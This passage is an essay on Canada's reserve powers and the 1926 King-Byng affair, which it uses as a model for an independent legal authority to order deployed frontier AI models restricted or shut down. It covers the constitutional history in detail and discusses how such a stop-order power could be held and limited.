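# Canada's Reserve Powers and the 1926 King-Byng Affair as a Model for an Independent Emergency Override over Frontier AI

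## Reserve powers, emergency powers and the AI override in question

The reserve powers of the Canadian Crown are a few legal powers that the Governor General, the King's representative in Canada, may in rare cases use without or against the prime minister's advice. The best-known use was in 1926, when Lord Byng refused to let Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King call an election. Constitutional scholars still disagree about whether Byng judged the situation correctly.

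An authority of this kind might suit a newer problem. If governments and businesses come to rely on a few very capable AI models, someone may one day need to halt one of them quickly when the cabinet is the wrong body to decide. The question is whether a country could build an independent power to do that from arrangements Canada already has. There appears to be no published proposal modelled on the reserve powers, so the comparison is an original argument, although the Canadian half of it rests on a large literature.

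### The Crown and its ministers

On paper, Canada's monarch is very powerful. Section 9 of the Constitution Act, 1867, the statute that created the country, declares executive authority "to continue and be vested in the Queen" (Library and Archives Canada copy). Lawyers call the monarch in this official capacity the Crown. The present King is Charles III, and Louise Arbour has represented him as Governor General since June 2026, according to ABC News' *Retired Supreme Court justice becomes Canada's Governor General* (2026). Morrison (2026), in *Exploring the history and role of Canada's Governor General*, describes duties that range from representing the country abroad to encouraging excellence and unity at home. The weightier legal duties include swearing in the prime minister and cabinet, summoning and dissolving Parliament, assenting to bills and signing cabinet orders into effect, according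 to the Governor General of Canada's web page *Constitutional Duties*.

Elected politicians control nearly all of these powers through advice, which here means a minister's formal recommendation to the Crown. By convention, the Crown normally has to follow it. The constitutional lawyer Patrick Monahan explains in *The Constitutional Role of the Governor General* that this is because nobody elected the Governor General, and a democracy could not tolerate an appointed official using such broad powers on personal judgement. The Governor General may still counsel or warn a prime minister in private.

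The prime minister's own authority comes from the elected House of Commons. Under the principle of responsible government, ministers govern only while the House supports them, and they answer to it for what the Crown does. This support is called confidence, and a government that loses it must resign or seek an election. *Parliaments and Ministries*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual, notes that no statute or standing order contains this rule. A vote can be a test of confidence because of the motion's wording, because the government has declared it one, or because its subject, such as the budget, is traditionally treated as decisive. The Speaker, who chairs the House, cannot rule on whether a vote is a test of confidence. Whether a government still has confidence is therefore open to some argument, and most disputes over the reserve powers start there.

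They also tend to involve dissolution or prorogation. Dissolution ends a Parliament and leads to an election. Prorogation ends only a session, so members keep their seats without an election, and the House does not meet until the next session opens. Prime ministers ordinarily ask for prorogation when the session's main business is done. But the House cannot vote when it is not sitting, so either can help a prime minister avoid a vote they are about to lose.

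Convention is the main thing that stops a prime minister from using them that way. *Convention* (2019), from the Centre for Constitutional Studies, defines a constitutional convention as an uncodified rule that binds political actors but that courts do not enforce. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Resolution to amend the Constitution* (1981) that judges may recognise that a convention exists, but that the penalty for breaking it is political, such as defeat or loss of office. To decide whether there was a convention in that case, the court used three questions from the British jurist Ivor Jennings: what are the precedents, did the people in them believe that a rule bound them, and is there a good reason for the rule? Jennings thought that one precedent with a good reason behind it may be enough to establish a convention, while a long string of precedents without a reason may establish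 nothing. Because the reserve powers have been used so rarely, whether a convention governs their use depends largely on the reason for the rule.

### The powers and their legal source

The Crown must normally accept advice, so a principle is needed to identify the exceptions. In *Discretion and the Reserve Powers of the Crown*, the political scientist Peter Russell says the Crown should reject advice only when that is necessary to protect parliamentary democracy. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Governor General of Canada* (2017) lists two established reserve powers: refusing a dissolution, and appointing or dismissing a prime minister. A third, refusing a prorogation, is more doubtful.

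Neither of the main legal texts uses the phrase "reserve power". Section 50 of the 1867 Act, reproduced in the Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*, gives each House of Commons a five-year term, "subject to be sooner dissolved by the Governor General". It does not mention a prime minister. The *Letters Patent Constituting the Office of the Governor General of Canada* (1947), in which George VI authorised the Governor General to exercise his powers in Canada, is a fuller source. Its second clause grants those powers generally, "with the advice of" the Privy Council, the formal body to which ministers belong. The clauses on appointing ministers, removing office-holders and proroguing or dissolving Parliament do not repeat those words. Mackenzie King, whom Byng had refused a dissolution in 1926, countersigned the document as prime minister.

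| Power | Legal text | When the discretion is real |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a prime minister | Letters Patent, clause IV (ministers) | No party has a clear claim to govern, or a prime minister dies |
| Dismissing a prime minister | Letters Patent, clause V (removal from office "upon sufficient cause") | A government has lost confidence and will neither resign nor call an election |
| Refusing dissolution | 1867 Act, section 50; Letters Patent, clause VI | The last election was recent and another leader could govern |
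| Refusing prorogation | Letters Patent, clause VI | Disputed; perhaps when a prime minister is escaping a vote of confidence |

The power to refuse dissolution has by far the best record. Russell cites a 1943 study by Eugene Forsey, the classic authority on the subject, which found 51 refusals across the parliamentary systems descended from Britain's. The reason for the power is also sound. A newly elected House should have a chance to show whether it can support a government before voters are sent back to the polls.

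The evidence that a Governor General can refuse prorogation is thinner. The scholars Nicholas MacDonald and James Bowden had argued that the Governor General has no discretion over prorogation while a prime minister retains confidence. They reasoned that no prime minister could avoid the House for long, since Parliament must sit at least once every twelve months and each new session opens with a test of confidence. Russell replied that shutting out a hostile House for most of a year would itself do grave damage to parliamentary government. He seems right, but the Governor General granted all three contested federal requests (in 1873, 2008 and 2009), so the power to refuse has not yet been exercised federally. Russell's evidence that the power exists is that the Governors General deliberated as if they could refuse, and that most politicians and scholars agreed they could.

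The list of reserve powers is not quite closed. In June 1896 Sir Charles Tupper's Conservatives lost an election, and Tupper, still in office, advised the Governor General, Lord Aberdeen, to appoint senators and fill other posts. Aberdeen refused. *The Origins of the Caretaker Convention in Tupper's Dismissal* (Bowden, 2022) attributes Tupper's resignation on 8 July to that refusal rather than to the election defeat.

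### Why a reserve power is not an emergency power

Canada's reserve powers are not a form of emergency government, in which a dormant authority takes effect in a crisis, and the comparison with AI depends on understanding why.

An emergency power lets the state act faster or further than the law usually allows, for instance by closing a border or seizing supplies. Canada's Emergencies Act gives the cabinet temporary powers of this kind. A reserve power instead protects the process by which a country chooses a government and holds it to account. Once the Governor General has used it, the decision goes back to Parliament or the voters. When Aberdeen refused Tupper's appointments, he left the Senate vacancies for a government that had won an election rather than picking other senators himself.

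The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Prerogative Powers* describes the Crown's powers as including remedies for "unusual emergencies", but its examples are an electoral deadlock and the death of a premier. In both cases, nobody has clear authority to govern. A flood or an invasion would not trigger the reserve powers as long as a government with the confidence of the House was in place to deal with it.

Monahan compares the Governor General to a referee, who should make sure the players settle the match themselves under rules they agreed in advance. The comparison is good, but it makes the job sound easier than it is. In December 2008 Prime Minister Stephen Harper, facing almost certain defeat in the House, asked Governor General Michaëlle Jean to prorogue Parliament for about seven weeks, and she agreed. Monahan defends her because the delay was limited and left the outcome to the politicians. Andrew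 Heard, a political scientist writing in *The Reserve Powers of the Crown*, thinks she should have refused, since a majority of members had already signed statements saying they were ready to vote the government out. Both want the decision handed back to the House, but they disagree about how soon. The timing mattered a great deal in 2008, because the coalition that meant to replace Harper fell apart during the wait.

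Most reserve powers are powers to refuse. By convention, the Governor General cannot prorogue Parliament on her own initiative and can only grant or refuse a request to do so. If she refuses, the House keeps sitting and its members can act as they would have without the request. Dismissing a prime minister is the exception, which is partly why it is so much more drastic.

### The override

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. A developer deploys a model by making it available for use as a chat service, as a component that other companies build into their software, or as a file that anyone can download and run. The override is a legal authority, held outside the cabinet and normally unused, to restrict or withdraw a deployed frontier model. The holder is the person or body entitled to use it. The holder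 acts by issuing a stop order, a binding order to restrict, suspend or shut down the system, and may do so only if certain facts, called the trigger, exist. Legislators have already proposed several forms of shutdown power over AI. The override differs from them in who holds it and how rarely it should be used.

The override is an emergency power in its effect, because a stop order switches off something that people are using. It does not protect an election or vote, so it cannot share the purpose of the reserve powers. But three features of how Canada holds those powers are worth copying: rare use, fixed limits and a non-partisan holder.

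The case for reserve powers begins with the problem that a cabinet has a stake in the results of its own decisions. Heard quotes the constitutional lawyer Peter Hogg, who argued that if the Governor General could refuse advice only after a government had lost a vote, a prime minister could always avoid the vote by closing Parliament first. A cabinet with sole control of an AI stop order would be in a similar position. It might shut down a model because the developer had embarrassed ministers, or spare one whose owners were friends of the government. It might also fail to act at all. If the tax office and the army both relied on the model, ministers would face the consequences of a shutdown immediately and publicly, while the danger remained uncertain, so it would seem reasonable each week to wait one more.

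Heard argues against leaving constitutional disputes to judges because courts can be too slow. A legal challenge to the federal election of October 2008 took 19 months to get through the Federal Court and one appeal, while some crises need an answer within days or hours. Courts can grant urgent orders faster than that, but only after somebody brings a case.

The three properties of rare use, fixed limits and a non-partisan holder do not transfer equally well to AI. Canada's reserve powers are rarely used, less because of any text than because using them is risky. Monahan expects a major constitutional crisis whenever a Governor General contradicts a prime minister over confidence, with unpredictable damage to the office itself, and a Governor General who knows this will be slow to act. The holder of an AI override would need a comparable reason for restraint. Fixed limits are even harder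 to transfer. The list of reserve powers is short, but Russell concedes that there is no precise formula for using them and that each case is a judgement call. Canadians can live with this because they have more than a century of precedent and argument to draw on. AI has no such history, so a statute would have to spell out the trigger that convention leaves vague. The non-partisan holder looks easiest to copy, since countries already have judges, auditors and central bankers, but none of them has had to order a working AI system offline against a government's wishes.

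Monahan's objection to unelected power still applies, and more strongly to the override than to the Crown. When a Governor General refuses a dissolution, an elected House remains in place to respond, whereas a stop order stands until somebody lifts it. The obvious remedy is ratification, under which the holder's decision lapses unless an accountable minister or a legislature adopts it within a set time. But if the minister sits in the cabinet whose judgement was in doubt, ratification returns the decision to the people the override was meant to bypass. A legislature is the better choice, though under responsible government the cabinet usually commands a majority there.

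## The crisis of 1926

No party had a majority in the House of Commons in 1926, so neither King nor Arthur Meighen, who replaced him as prime minister, could count on its support. Four days after Byng refused King an election, the House voted out the government that his refusal had put in office, and in September voters returned King to power. Other disputes also influenced both votes, so neither was a clear verdict on Byng.

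### The 1925 election and a disputed promise

According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *King-Byng Affair*, the general election of 29 October 1925 returned 116 Conservatives, 101 Liberals, and a combined 28 Progressives, Labour members and independents. Arthur Meighen's Conservatives were the largest party but fell seven seats short of the 123 needed for a majority, and the Progressives, a farmers' party, held the balance of power. King, the Liberal prime minister since 1921, lost his seat, as did eight of his ministers.

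King stayed in office anyway. Byng privately advised him to resign, but King answered that his party's members insisted he meet the new House, where he expected the Progressives to support him. The Canadian Encyclopedia says he had the right to do this. Harnish's *Unintended Consequences*, a study of the affair that draws on King's diaries, says King broke convention by not asking Byng to send for Meighen. The Encyclopedia's view is more persuasive, because nobody could be sure who had the House's confidence until it met.

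Byng let King carry on. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Byng, Julian Hedworth George, 1st Viscount Byng*, his condition was that King not ask for a dissolution until Meighen had had a chance to show whether he could govern, and King agreed. King later denied this. In a conversation eight months afterwards, according to King's diary, Byng recalled a looser understanding that the House would decide who should lead.

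The difference is important because the House did decide. It met on 7 January 1926, and a week later the government survived a vote on its right to office, with 19 Progressives siding with the Liberals and five with the Conservatives. If King had promised only to accept the House's choice, he had kept his word, but if he had promised to let Meighen try to govern before any new election, that promise still applied in June.

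The question did not arise for some months. King returned to the House through a Saskatchewan by-election, won the support of the two Labour members with an old-age pension bill, and passed a budget in April with Progressive votes.

### The customs scandal

The customs scandal that ended this had begun before the election. Officials in the Department of Customs and Excise had been helping smugglers bring goods in from the United States. Early in 1925 R. Percy Sparks, who chaired a business group called the Commercial Protective Association, took the matter to King and wanted him to dismiss Joseph Bisaillon, the chief preventive officer in Montreal. King agreed that Bisaillon had to go, but Harnish found that he waited until after the election. King wrote in his diary that a dismissal "may lead to exposure that will seriously affect some of our party friends". He also moved the minister responsible,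 Jacques Bureau, to the Senate. The association lost patience and gave its evidence to the Conservatives.

In February Henry Stevens, a Conservative from Vancouver, persuaded the House to set up a committee of inquiry. When it reported in June, the Conservatives moved to censure the government. If the motion passed, King could hardly claim the confidence of the House. The vote was difficult for the Progressives, who did not want a Conservative government but, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's entry on King, had identified their party with honest government.

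King tried to delay the censure vote with amendments. On Friday 25 June the House rejected an attempt to remove the censure from the motion. By the weekend the government had lost two votes, both of which the Governor General of Canada's *Lord Byng* describes as procedural, and the vote on the censure itself was still to come. King had not formally lost the confidence of the House, but he had good reason to think he would lose it on the next sitting day.

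### King asks and Byng refuses

On the Saturday morning, King's cabinet agreed that dissolution was the only option and prepared answers to the objections Byng might raise. King saw Byng that afternoon. Harnish's account of their conversation comes from King's diary, so it gives King's side, although Byng's letters agree with it on the main points.

King argued that nobody could govern with the present House, and that Byng could not refuse him an election and then grant one to somebody else. Byng gave three reasons for refusing: Meighen had been entitled to govern after the 1925 election, the House had now turned against King, and, in Byng's opinion, so had the country. King countered that the House had backed him in January, when Meighen had the same chance to win its support and failed. He told Byng that a Governor General was "not an umpire" and had to accept a prime minister's advice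 or take the consequences. This contradicts Monahan's comparison of the office to a referee.

Both men appealed to precedent. King said that no British sovereign, or sovereign's representative, had refused a request for an election in a hundred years. Forsey's later count of refusals around the Empire showed that this was too broad, and in writing King limited the claim to Britain and to Canada since Confederation in 1867. Byng accepted the narrower claim but replied that no prime minister had ever asked for an election to escape a vote of censure.

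King then warned Byng that refusing him a dissolution and granting one to a political opponent would become an election issue and damage Byng, the Crown and Canada's ties with Britain. He also asked whether Byng would grant Meighen an election if the House rejected Meighen too. Byng would not commit himself, but said King could trust him to take account of the point. King took this to mean that Byng would refuse Meighen as well. This was a serious misunderstanding, and King acted on it for most of the following week.

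On Monday 28 June, King asked Byng to sign an order-in-council for dissolution, a cabinet order that needed the Governor General's signature. Byng refused, and King resigned at once. In his resignation letter, *King's Position on Constitutional Authority of Prime Minister* (King, 1926), he said that the refusal would raise "a grave constitutional question". He also reminded Byng that he had repeatedly urged him to cable London first and ask the Secretary of State for the Dominions, the British minister who dealt with the self-governing countries of the Empire, what to do. King offered to let Byng hold back the resignation until a reply came.

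King's request that Byng consult London was odd, since King had spent years resisting direction from there, and Byng told him so. King's stated reason was that Byng had come to Canada under British instructions. He can hardly have expected a helpful answer, since he had told Byng that the minister responsible, Leo Amery, would like to see King out of office and out of the country. But waiting for a reply would have kept King in office with the censure motion still undecided.

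Byng gave different explanations in two letters. Writing to King on 29 June, he reduced the dispute to "only one point at issue". He thought that Meighen had not had a chance to govern and that "all reasonable expedients" should come before another election. He did not mention the promise of 1925. Writing to Amery the next day, he made the much broader claim that a Governor General had an "absolute right" to grant or refuse a dissolution. He wrote that a Governor General should take the prime minister's advice nine times out of ten, but could reject advice that he considered "wrong and unfair, and not for the welfare of the people".

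Anyone could test the first reason by watching whether Meighen could govern. The second would justify refusing almost any advice a Governor General disliked. Scholars who defend Byng generally rely on something close to the first.

Byng also told Amery that he had not cabled because he knew Canadian conditions better than London did, and because any reply might have made Canadians feel that Britain was taking part in their politics. He wanted the responsibility to be his alone, and wrote that an unwise act by a Governor General "can only involve himself". Amery replied on 3 July, praising him for turning down a "preposterous suggestion". Amery had already telegraphed on 1 July that his office had no right to decide an internal Canadian matter, so the cable King wanted would probably have changed nothing.

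### Meighen's ministry

Byng could not bear the consequences alone, because refusing King an election was useless unless someone else would govern. King declined to advise him on a successor and went to the House. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the sitting lasted a few minutes, and King announced that there was no government and that he was no longer prime minister.

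Byng sent for Meighen, who asked for time, consulted the former Conservative prime minister Robert Borden, and accepted shortly before midnight. Harnish thinks Meighen would probably have won a majority if he had declined and fought the Liberals while they were on the defensive. But Meighen had been saying for months that he was ready to govern, and his party would have been furious if he had refused. Thirty years later, he also recalled fearing that people would treat a refusal as "a rebuke to Lord Byng". If he had refused, Byng would have had little choice but to call King back.

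In 1926, a member of the House who took paid office as a minister had to give up the seat and win it again in a by-election. Opponents normally let the new minister stand unopposed, so the by-election was usually a formality. But appointing a full cabinet could have brought down Meighen's government, because it would have removed a dozen or more Conservative votes from a House in which he had none to spare. Parliament abolished the rule in 1931.

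Meighen gave up his own seat on becoming prime minister, but he put six colleagues in charge of departments as acting ministers, without ministerial pay, so that they could keep theirs. This stretched the six thinly. According to Library and Archives Canada's *Thirteenth Ministry*, Stevens, who had led the attack over customs, took charge of Customs and Excise, Agriculture, the Interior, and Trade and Commerce. The six did not take an oath of office, but by Canadian custom and precedent they could exercise the full powers of ministers.

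The new government won its first few votes, including one censuring its predecessor. King had tried to avoid the censure by asking Bureau to resign from the Senate, hoping this would satisfy the Progressives, but Bureau did not resign. King then challenged the status of the acting ministers. He argued that if they legally ran their departments, they held office and should have given up their seats, and that if they did not hold office, they had no right to govern.

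Forsey later concluded that Meighen's arrangement was legal, but in the House the argument that it was illegal gave Progressives who disliked supporting Meighen a respectable reason to stop. Early on 2 July, a Liberal motion against the acting ministers passed by one vote, 96 to 95, according to a Reuters telegram published in the Evening Post as *A Short Life* (1926).

One of the 96 votes was a mistake. Thomas Bird, a Progressive, voted even though he was paired with Donald Kennedy, who was absent. Pairing is an arrangement between two members meant to stop an absence from changing a result. Bird's mistake is a well-known part of the affair, but it did not decide the vote alone. Without his vote there would have been a tie, which the Speaker, a Liberal, would have broken. Meighen could not vote either, because he had given up his seat, and he watched from the gallery. If Bird had abstained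 and Meighen had been able to vote, the government would have survived by one vote.

Members voted on the status of six ministers, a question that arose only because of Byng's refusal and the seat rule, but never on whether Byng should have refused King. A legislature responsible for ratifying a stop order could similarly end up voting on how the holder had filled out the paperwork instead of on the order itself.

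Later on 2 July Meighen asked for a dissolution, and Byng granted it. King had expected Byng to call him back and grant him the election instead. Byng reasoned that a House which had just censured King's government could not be said to support it. The decision was consistent with his letter to King, in which he had asked only that Meighen have a chance, and Meighen had now had one. But it also meant that within five days Byng had refused an election to a Liberal and granted one to a Conservative, which King had warned him against.

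### The September election

King saw himself as defending the right of elected ministers to have their advice followed, and of the voters to settle who should govern. In the campaign he made this a question of national independence, with a British governor interfering in Canadian affairs. Byng believed that he had protected the House's chance to find another government, and had protected Canada from a decision made in London. Both men thought they were defending Canadian self-government. Meighen said the issue was corruption. He wrote that King had tried to run away from Parliament's judgement and had then "hatched a constitutional issue to act as a smoke screen".

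Byng's position kept him from answering his critics in public. E. J. Garland, a Progressive, accused Meighen of making the Governor General a party to the "deliberate theft of the people's legislation". Liberals called Meighen a dictator, arguing that he was the only lawful minister in the country until he swore in a regular cabinet on 13 July. In a newspaper page from the time, held by UNB Libraries, King doubts whether a proclamation passed on by a civil servant was sufficient notice of the dissolution.

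The country voted on 14 September.

| Party | Seats, October 1925 | Seats, September 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 116 | 91 |
| Liberal | 101 | 116 |
| Liberal-Progressive | none | 10 |
| Others | 28 | 28 |

King had a majority of the 245 seats with the support of the Liberal-Progressives, moderate Progressives who had agreed to work with the Liberals. The Canadian Encyclopedia lists 128 seats for the Liberals, apparently by including their allies. Meighen lost his seat again and soon gave up the Conservative leadership.

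The election result was weaker evidence of a public judgement against Byng than King and many other Canadians took it to be. The Conservatives won more votes across the country than the Liberals, about 1.48 million to 1.40 million. King's biographer, Blair Neatby, thinks the constitutional issue helped King by distracting voters from the customs scandal, but he attributes the result mainly to the five years King had spent winning back the farmers. In a number of constituencies, that work had produced a single candidate where a Liberal and a Progressive might otherwise have split the vote.

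Still, Mackenzie King, whose advice Byng had refused, came back with a majority, and Arthur Meighen, who had agreed to replace him, lost the leadership of his party. Later Governors General could draw a lesson from that result without knowing why people had voted as they did.

### What King planned

For about forty years, most writers believed that King had planned the crisis. They did not have his diaries and inferred a plan from how well events turned out for him. They thought he had provoked Byng into refusing an election, let Meighen take office and fail, and then campaigned on the constitution to draw attention away from the customs scandal. Harnish, who had the diaries, argues that King wanted an election because he was about to lose a vote, sincerely believed that Byng had no right to refuse, and afterwards improvised in anger.

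King's diary entries from that weekend support much of this. After the first conversation with Byng he wrote that he "felt much relieved" at the prospect of leaving office. On Sunday he noted what he thought was his last drive to his country house in a government car as prime minister. Liberals were blaming him for the 1925 result, and many wanted Charles Dunning of Saskatchewan to replace him. Once he had resigned, his first idea was to defeat Meighen in the House and take office again, which would have been a strange aim if he had deliberately arranged to fight an election as the injured party.

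Harnish probably goes too far in denying that King had any strategy. King had not engineered Byng's refusal, but he could see how it might be useful. Neatby quotes another diary entry from the same Sunday in which King predicted that Meighen would "not go far" and thought the Liberals' chances in a general election were good. King had also described the coming campaign to Byng the day before, when he warned him about refusing one leader and obliging the other.

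King's surprise on 2 July seems real. He wrote that he "could not believe" Byng would "deliver himself so completely into my hands", and he headed an entry "Bills Payable, August". Most likely, he misjudged Byng twice, expecting him first to grant the election and then to refuse Meighen, and very quickly understood how useful the second mistake was to him. This is less comforting than the old story of a master plan, because few politicians could have designed the crisis in advance but many could have exploited it once it had happened. A minister whose decision an AI override had reversed could likewise exploit the reversal without having planned it.

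### The Imperial Conference and the Governor General

King had been back in office for only a few weeks when the prime ministers of Britain and the dominions, the Empire's self-governing countries, met in London for the Imperial Conference of 1926. The crisis had nearly delayed the conference. In July, two British members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, about postponing it because of the situation in Canada, but he would not say whether it would be postponed (Hansard, 1926).

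J. B. M. Hertzog of South Africa pressed hardest for change, threatening to take his country out of the Commonwealth unless the conference declared the dominions independent. Harnish writes that Hertzog and King used the Canadian crisis to demand changes from Britain. Neatby instead describes King as a mediator who had not started the discussion and preferred a declaration of autonomy to one of independence. If Neatby is right, the conference would probably have redefined the dominions' status even if Byng had signed King's order.

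The conference's agreed statement, the Balfour Declaration, described Britain and the dominions as "autonomous Communities within the British Empire, equal in status". Until then, the Governor General had represented both the Crown and the British government in Canada. The conference limited the role to representing the Crown, declaring that a Governor General was not the "representative or agent" of the government in London. It added that British ministers should not advise the King on a dominion's affairs against the views of that dominion's government. In 1931 the British Parliament put the dominions' new status into law in the Statute of Westminster.

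Byng had followed the same principle for years. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, he had declined to act as London's representative and thought that Britain should send a diplomat to Ottawa instead. The conference made his personal practice the rule for every dominion. It also meant that a Governor General no longer had a British minister to cable for instructions, as King had urged Byng to do in June.

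Neither change dealt with when a Governor General could refuse a dissolution, so the conference left Canadians to argue over what Byng had done. But Harnish takes the conference's rule on advice to mean that each dominion could now recommend who should represent the Crown there. A Governor General was therefore less dependent on London than Byng had been, and more dependent on the Canadian cabinet, whose advice he might one day have to refuse.

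## What limits the reserve powers after 1926

The King-Byng affair left Canada without an agreed rule about when a Governor General may refuse an election. Some argue that the voters rejected what Byng did, so a prime minister's advice to dissolve Parliament is now binding. Others argue that Byng was right and a successor could do the same. Some accept that he had the power but think he used it badly, because Meighen could not govern.

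The written law gives the Governor General the power to dissolve Parliament but does not require the Governor General to do so on request. Any such duty would have to come from convention.

### The voters' verdict

The simplest argument that a Governor General must follow the prime minister's advice is that voters settled the matter when they returned King to office. *The Coming Elections*, a newspaper report sent from Vancouver in July 1926, describes the Liberals pledging to campaign on the constitutional question. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *King-Byng Affair (Plain-Language Summary)*, no Governor General has publicly refused a prime minister's advice since then, so those who believe in a "King-Byng convention" against refusal can also cite a hundred years of practice.

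Russell doubts that the election was a verdict on Byng. He thinks old-age pensions and other Liberal promises mattered more, and that King's anti-British rhetoric confused an issue on which Byng could not give his side. Given what the Liberals had pledged, Russell probably understates how much they campaigned against Byng. But the issues a party campaigns on do not show why people voted for it. Even a clear vote against Byng would have been ambiguous, because some voters may have thought that a Governor General had no right to refuse a dissolution, and others that he had the right but used it on the wrong occasion.

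The hundred years without a public refusal are also weak evidence that a Governor General is not free to refuse. Almost every request is reasonable, so even a Governor General who was free to refuse would grant nearly all of them. And if a Governor General had privately talked a prime minister out of an improper request, the public would never have heard of it.

### Dawson and Forsey

The political scientist Robert MacGregor Dawson published a better argument for binding advice in October 1926. James Bowden quotes Dawson's article at length in *Dawson and Forsey Clash on the Prorogation of 2008 and Over Responsible Government* (2012), on his blog Parliamentum. Dawson thought King's advice was bad and that Byng was entitled to object to it and to warn King about it. But if King insisted, Byng "should have shrugged his shoulders and granted the dissolution". King would then have had to defend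 his request to the voters, who could remove him but not Byng.

Dawson did make an exception for a prime minister whose government loses its majority in an election and who asks for another election before the new House has met. The Governor General should refuse that request and dismiss him. Bowden says this happened in Newfoundland in 1971, when the Lieutenant Governor, who represents the Crown in a province, forced Premier Joey Smallwood to resign. King's request fell outside the exception because the House had met in January and kept him in office for more than five months.

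Eugene Forsey thought the prime minister was the greater danger. *The Right to Refuse First Ministers' Advice as a Democratic Reform* (Chamberlain, 2021) sets out his reasoning, which depends on a thought experiment. A prime minister's party wins the most seats but not a majority, and the other parties defeat the government in the House. The prime minister asks for a new election instead of letting somebody else govern. The second election gives much the same result, so the prime minister asks for a third. If the prime minister's advice is always binding, the Governor General has to keep agreeing. Forsey called this "constitutional ping-pong". It lets the prime minister turn to either the House or the voters, whichever is friendlier at the time.

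A guaranteed election would also discourage members from voting against the government. If an election always follows a government's defeat, members who vote against it put their own seats at risk, and a prime minister can use that threat to stay in office when the House would prefer someone else. If the Governor General may instead ask another leader to form a government, members may be able to replace the prime minister and keep their seats.

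Forsey's 1943 study defended Byng on the circumstances. The House was debating a motion of censure, and an election would have stopped it from reaching a decision. The last election had been only eight months earlier. The leader of the largest party was willing to take office, and some of the Progressives had been voting with him. Forsey did not think that an appeal to the people was automatically democratic. He thought the Governor General should refuse an election if the prime minister was using it to escape the House's judgement.

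The 1926 election suggests that voters are a weak check on a prime minister who abuses the power to call elections, though Dawson would answer that they can punish him. King won a majority after giving what Dawson himself considered bad advice. Voters also had smuggling, pensions and the price of wheat to consider, and each had only one vote with which to judge everything. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of what they thought of Byng's conduct.

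Forsey's position has a different weakness. He wrote that the reserve powers would stay in reserve as long as cabinets observed "ordinary constitutional decency". Bowden rightly objects that this standard is broad and potentially arbitrary. It resembles Byng's claim, in his letter to Amery, that he could reject advice he considered wrong and unfair. Forsey's case is much stronger when it depends on the date of the last election and the state of the parties than on a Governor General's sense of decency.

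Forsey and Dawson both accepted that a Governor General must sometimes refuse, but they disagreed about how bad things had to be first. Their positions were closer than the personal tone of the quarrel suggests. In 1990, long after Dawson's death, Forsey described him as one of King's apologists, and Bowden, who sides with Dawson, reports being called an apologist for Harper.

Official guidance is close to Dawson's position. A 1968 government manual, which Bowden and Nicholas MacDonald brought to light in 2011, says that a Governor General may reject advice to dissolve Parliament only in "rare and almost indefinable circumstances", when the constitution needs protection. It leaves no discretion over prorogation. Bowden treats the manual as a description of how Canada's system actually works, rather than how Forsey's followers would like it to work. The manual is good evidence of what officials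 believed, but its account of when the cabinet may be overruled deserves some suspicion because those officials worked for the cabinet.

### Whether Byng misjudged Meighen's support

King came close to accepting that Byng had the power to refuse him. According to Russell, King conceded in the House that the refusal would have been correct if Meighen's government could survive there. That leaves the narrower complaint that Byng should have known it could not survive.

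The evidence is mixed. On the afternoon after King resigned, Meighen told Byng that he had informal promises of support from some Progressives. The next day the Progressive leader, Robert Forke, gave Byng a confidential memorandum saying that his members were prepared "to act fairly with the new administration" and help it finish the session. The first votes seemed to confirm this. The House censured King's government by a majority of ten, then rejected King's motion against Meighen's fiscal policy by seven.

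But Forke's assurance was unreliable. Harnish records that he resigned as Progressive leader the same day Byng asked him to support the Conservatives, and that he told King he doubted his party would stay united. Byng also received both assurances after he had refused King. Russell excuses this because King resigned immediately and left Byng no time to ask. This is only partly convincing, because King had raised the subject two days earlier. Still, if Byng had spent the weekend asking the Leader of the Opposition whether he could replace a sitting prime minister, Liberals would have accused Byng of plotting against King.

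Russell sides with Byng and blames Meighen for treating a one-vote defeat as final. It is fairest to judge Byng on what he could have known on 28 June. He had good reason to think Meighen might govern, but no firm promise. Under King's version of the test, whether the refusal was right depended on later votes, which no Governor General could know in advance. The holder of an AI override would have the same problem if people judged a stop order only by whether the model later proved dangerous.

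### The Jennings test in court

Ivor Jennings's three questions offer a more orderly way to decide whether 1926 made advice binding. They concern the precedents, the beliefs of the people involved and the reason for the rule. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted them in the Patriation Reference of 1981 (*Constitutional Amendment References 1981*). Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wanted the British Parliament to change Canada's constitution one last time and then give up its power over it, a step called patriation. Only two of the ten provinces agreed, and the others asked the courts whether he could go ahead without them.

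The judges held by seven to two that no law required the provinces' consent, but by six to three that a convention did. Russell (2011), in *The Patriation and Quebec Veto References*, explains why the majority found a convention. Precedents suggested that Ottawa needed provincial agreement for changes of this kind, and the behaviour of prime ministers and premiers showed that they felt bound to obtain it. The reason for the rule was that Canada is a federation, in which one level of government should not rewrite the other's powers alone. The majority did not say how many provinces had to agree.

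It also did not order Trudeau to do anything. He could legally have gone to London the next day, and his justice minister, Jean Chrétien, at first threatened to do so. Instead, Trudeau went back to the premiers, and by early November every province except Quebec had agreed to a revised plan. The convention had changed the government's course in about six weeks, even though no court would enforce it. Livingstone (2025), writing about a later prorogation, likewise argues that officials must enforce conventions but judges should not.

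Quebec then asked whether convention gave it a veto. In December 1982 the Court unanimously said no, because it found no evidence that the prime minister and the other premiers had ever felt bound by such a rule. Russell criticises the judges for avoiding the question of principle, whether Canada could properly change Quebec's powers without the province's consent. The decision also exposes a weakness in Jennings's second question. If a convention exists only when the people it binds accept it, they can help to defeat it by refusing to accept it.

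In 2010, the House of Commons voted 139 to 134 that a prime minister should not advise a prorogation of more than seven days without its approval. The governing Conservatives voted against the motion, and Russell concludes that it could not create a convention while the prime minister rejected it.

### Applying the test to 1926

The rule to test is that a Governor General must grant an election whenever a prime minister asks for one.

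The precedents weigh against the claim that a Governor General had to grant a dissolution whenever a prime minister asked for one. King could say that no Governor General had refused a Canadian prime minister since Confederation, but Lieutenant Governors had refused premiers in Quebec in 1879, New Brunswick in 1883 and British Columbia in 1903. Forsey also lists 51 refusals across the British parliamentary systems. The unbroken federal record shows what Governors General usually did, but to show that they had no choice, King would have needed cases in which one wanted to refuse and felt unable to.

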